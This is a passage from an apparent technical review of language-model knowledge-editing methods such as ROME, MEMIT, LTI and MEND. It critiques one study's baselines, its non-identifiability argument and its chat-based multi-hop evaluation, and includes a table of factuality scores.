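LTI may also have been at a disadvantage, because its loss weights need tuning for each model. Ye and colleagues followed the original paper's settings but don't say which weights they used for Llama-3.1, a model that paper didn't cover. Their clamp was also much looser than those Zhang and colleagues used on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

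So the experiment is good evidence that the high learning rate made MEMIT a poor baseline, but only weak evidence that constraints add nothing to a well-tuned one. It also covers only one model and one random seed. A fairer test would tune the rate and clamp separately for each method, then compare overfitting at equal paraphrase scores. The closest test so far is by Wang and colleagues. Their attention penalty beat several retuned versions of ROME, but none of those versions used a learning rate below 0.05.

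New constraints need the same check. *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, from November 2026, adds a penalty on the total absolute change to MEMIT's loss, where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the original state and *m* the new one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{MEMIT} + \lambda_1\,\|m - m_0\|_1$$

The penalty favours vectors that change only a few entries, whereas Adam's first step changes nearly all of them by the same amount. A lower learning rate would also shrink the unnecessary changes, so it may provide some of the same benefit without the penalty.

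### Many edited models fit the same sentence

Ye and colleagues present the learning rate as an example of a more general problem called non-identifiability, which they take from theoretical work by Patrik Reizinger and others. A language model defines a next-token distribution for every possible preceding text, or prefix. Training data constrain these distributions only for prefixes that occur in the data. If *p* is the distribution of the data, and models *A* and *B* agree on every prefix that has a positive probability under *p*, then

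$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,P_A) = D_{KL}(p\,\|\,P_B)$$

however much the models differ elsewhere.

The training data in model editing are usually a single sentence. Suppose two edited models both give "Steve Jobs" a probability of 95% after "Microsoft is founded by". When asked where Microsoft is headquartered, one outputs "Redmond" and the other outputs "Steve Jobs". The edited-fact loss is the same for both, so minimizing it does not favor the first model.

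Other influences, which Ye and colleagues call inductive biases, must determine the choice between them. Some are deliberate, such as ROME's choice of layer or LTI's constraints, while others are side effects of engineering choices, such as the learning rate and the clamp. Even a deliberate bias can be ambiguous, which is how they explain MEMIT's overfitting to the subject.

They describe three ways to get a better solution. The first is to add training examples until the difficult questions are no longer new, as Zhang and colleagues did with true facts about the subject. The second is to design the biases by hand, as ROME and its descendants do. The third is to train a second network to learn the biases, as MEND does, but this takes many examples of good edits, which are hard to get.

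The argument is sound, but it proves less than Ye and colleagues suggest when they call it a fundamental obstacle. It also applies to ordinary training. Most long conversations are prefixes that never occurred in the training data, and models handle many of them well. Non-identifiability means that a low loss can't guarantee good answers to new questions, but the answers may still be good. An edit also starts from a model that already gives the correct location for Microsoft's headquarters, so a sufficiently small change should leave that answer intact. In this sense, a low learning rate is itself a constraint, because it limits how far each entry of the vector can move.

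### Multi-hop questions in a chat

Ye and colleagues also argue that the usual text-completion tests underestimate edited models, so they sent EVOKE's multi-hop questions to edited models as ordinary chat messages, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for fluency and for "factuality", which here means the quality of its reasoning from the new fact. On a sample of 100 replies, DeepSeek's factuality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88.

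The table gives the average factuality scores, rescaled to 100.

| | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME averaged 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, with 56.7% of replies getting the top score and 24.2% getting zero. In one success, a MEMIT edit had moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. Asked for the official languages of the station's country, Qwen3.5 named German, French, Italian and Romansh. A zero usually means that the reply relied on the old fact or rejected the new one. In one case, the model began with the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

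Ye and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, meaning that the model combines the edited fact with others it had already learned. In most of the correct replies, the model wrote out this reasoning. After a ROME edit, 81.3% of Qwen3.5's correct answers worked through the two facts in order, compared with 75% before editing.

This helps explain why the same model can fail the completion test. A reply that begins "Steve Jobs attended Reed College" correctly answers the question about the founder's college, but it starts with the edit target, so the completion test would count a high probability for those first words as overfitting. ROME's multi-hop overfit rate of 30.17% on Qwen3.5 may therefore include some cases where the model was starting a reasonable answer. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains, because Ye and colleagues changed both the question format and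 the scoring method.

They write that they are the first to observe such generalisation, but Meng and colleagues had already published examples in 2022. After a ROME edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. Meng and colleagues called this compositionality. The newer work adds a measurement of how often it happens.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that generalisation depends strongly on a model's general ability. With ROME and MEMIT, scores rise with the models' ability, from left to right in the table. But Qwen1.5-0.5B already scores 47.4 with MEMIT, and Qwen3.5-9B, with about 18 times as many parameters, scores only 13 points higher. With fine-tuning and MEND, scores don't rise steadily.

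The chat results make multi-hop overfitting look less serious for models that can write out their reasoning, but they don't show the same for other questions about the edited subject. For example, answering "When was Microsoft founded?" involves no intermediate step where "Steve Jobs" is the right answer. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, all four models favour the edit target more than half the time on these questions, and the rates on Qwen1.5-0.5B are 96% for ROME and 89% for MEMIT. Ye and colleagues tested this only as text completion. The rate might be lower in a chat, but nobody has checked.

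One of their examples suggests that the problem can persist there. A MEMIT edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play by Federico García Lorca, to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, Qwen3.5 correctly named places in India and Sri Lanka, but it also got the play's genre wrong, calling it a "Tamil epic poem". The factuality score is a poor measure of such damage because its scoring guide is mainly about whether the reply uses the new fact.

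Ye and colleagues did not run LTI or low-rate MEMIT in the chat test, so it is unknown whether less overfitting leads to better replies. Completion scores do not reliably predict the quality of replies. On Qwen3.5, MEMIT has a slightly lower multi-hop overfit rate than ROME, but its factuality score is five points lower.
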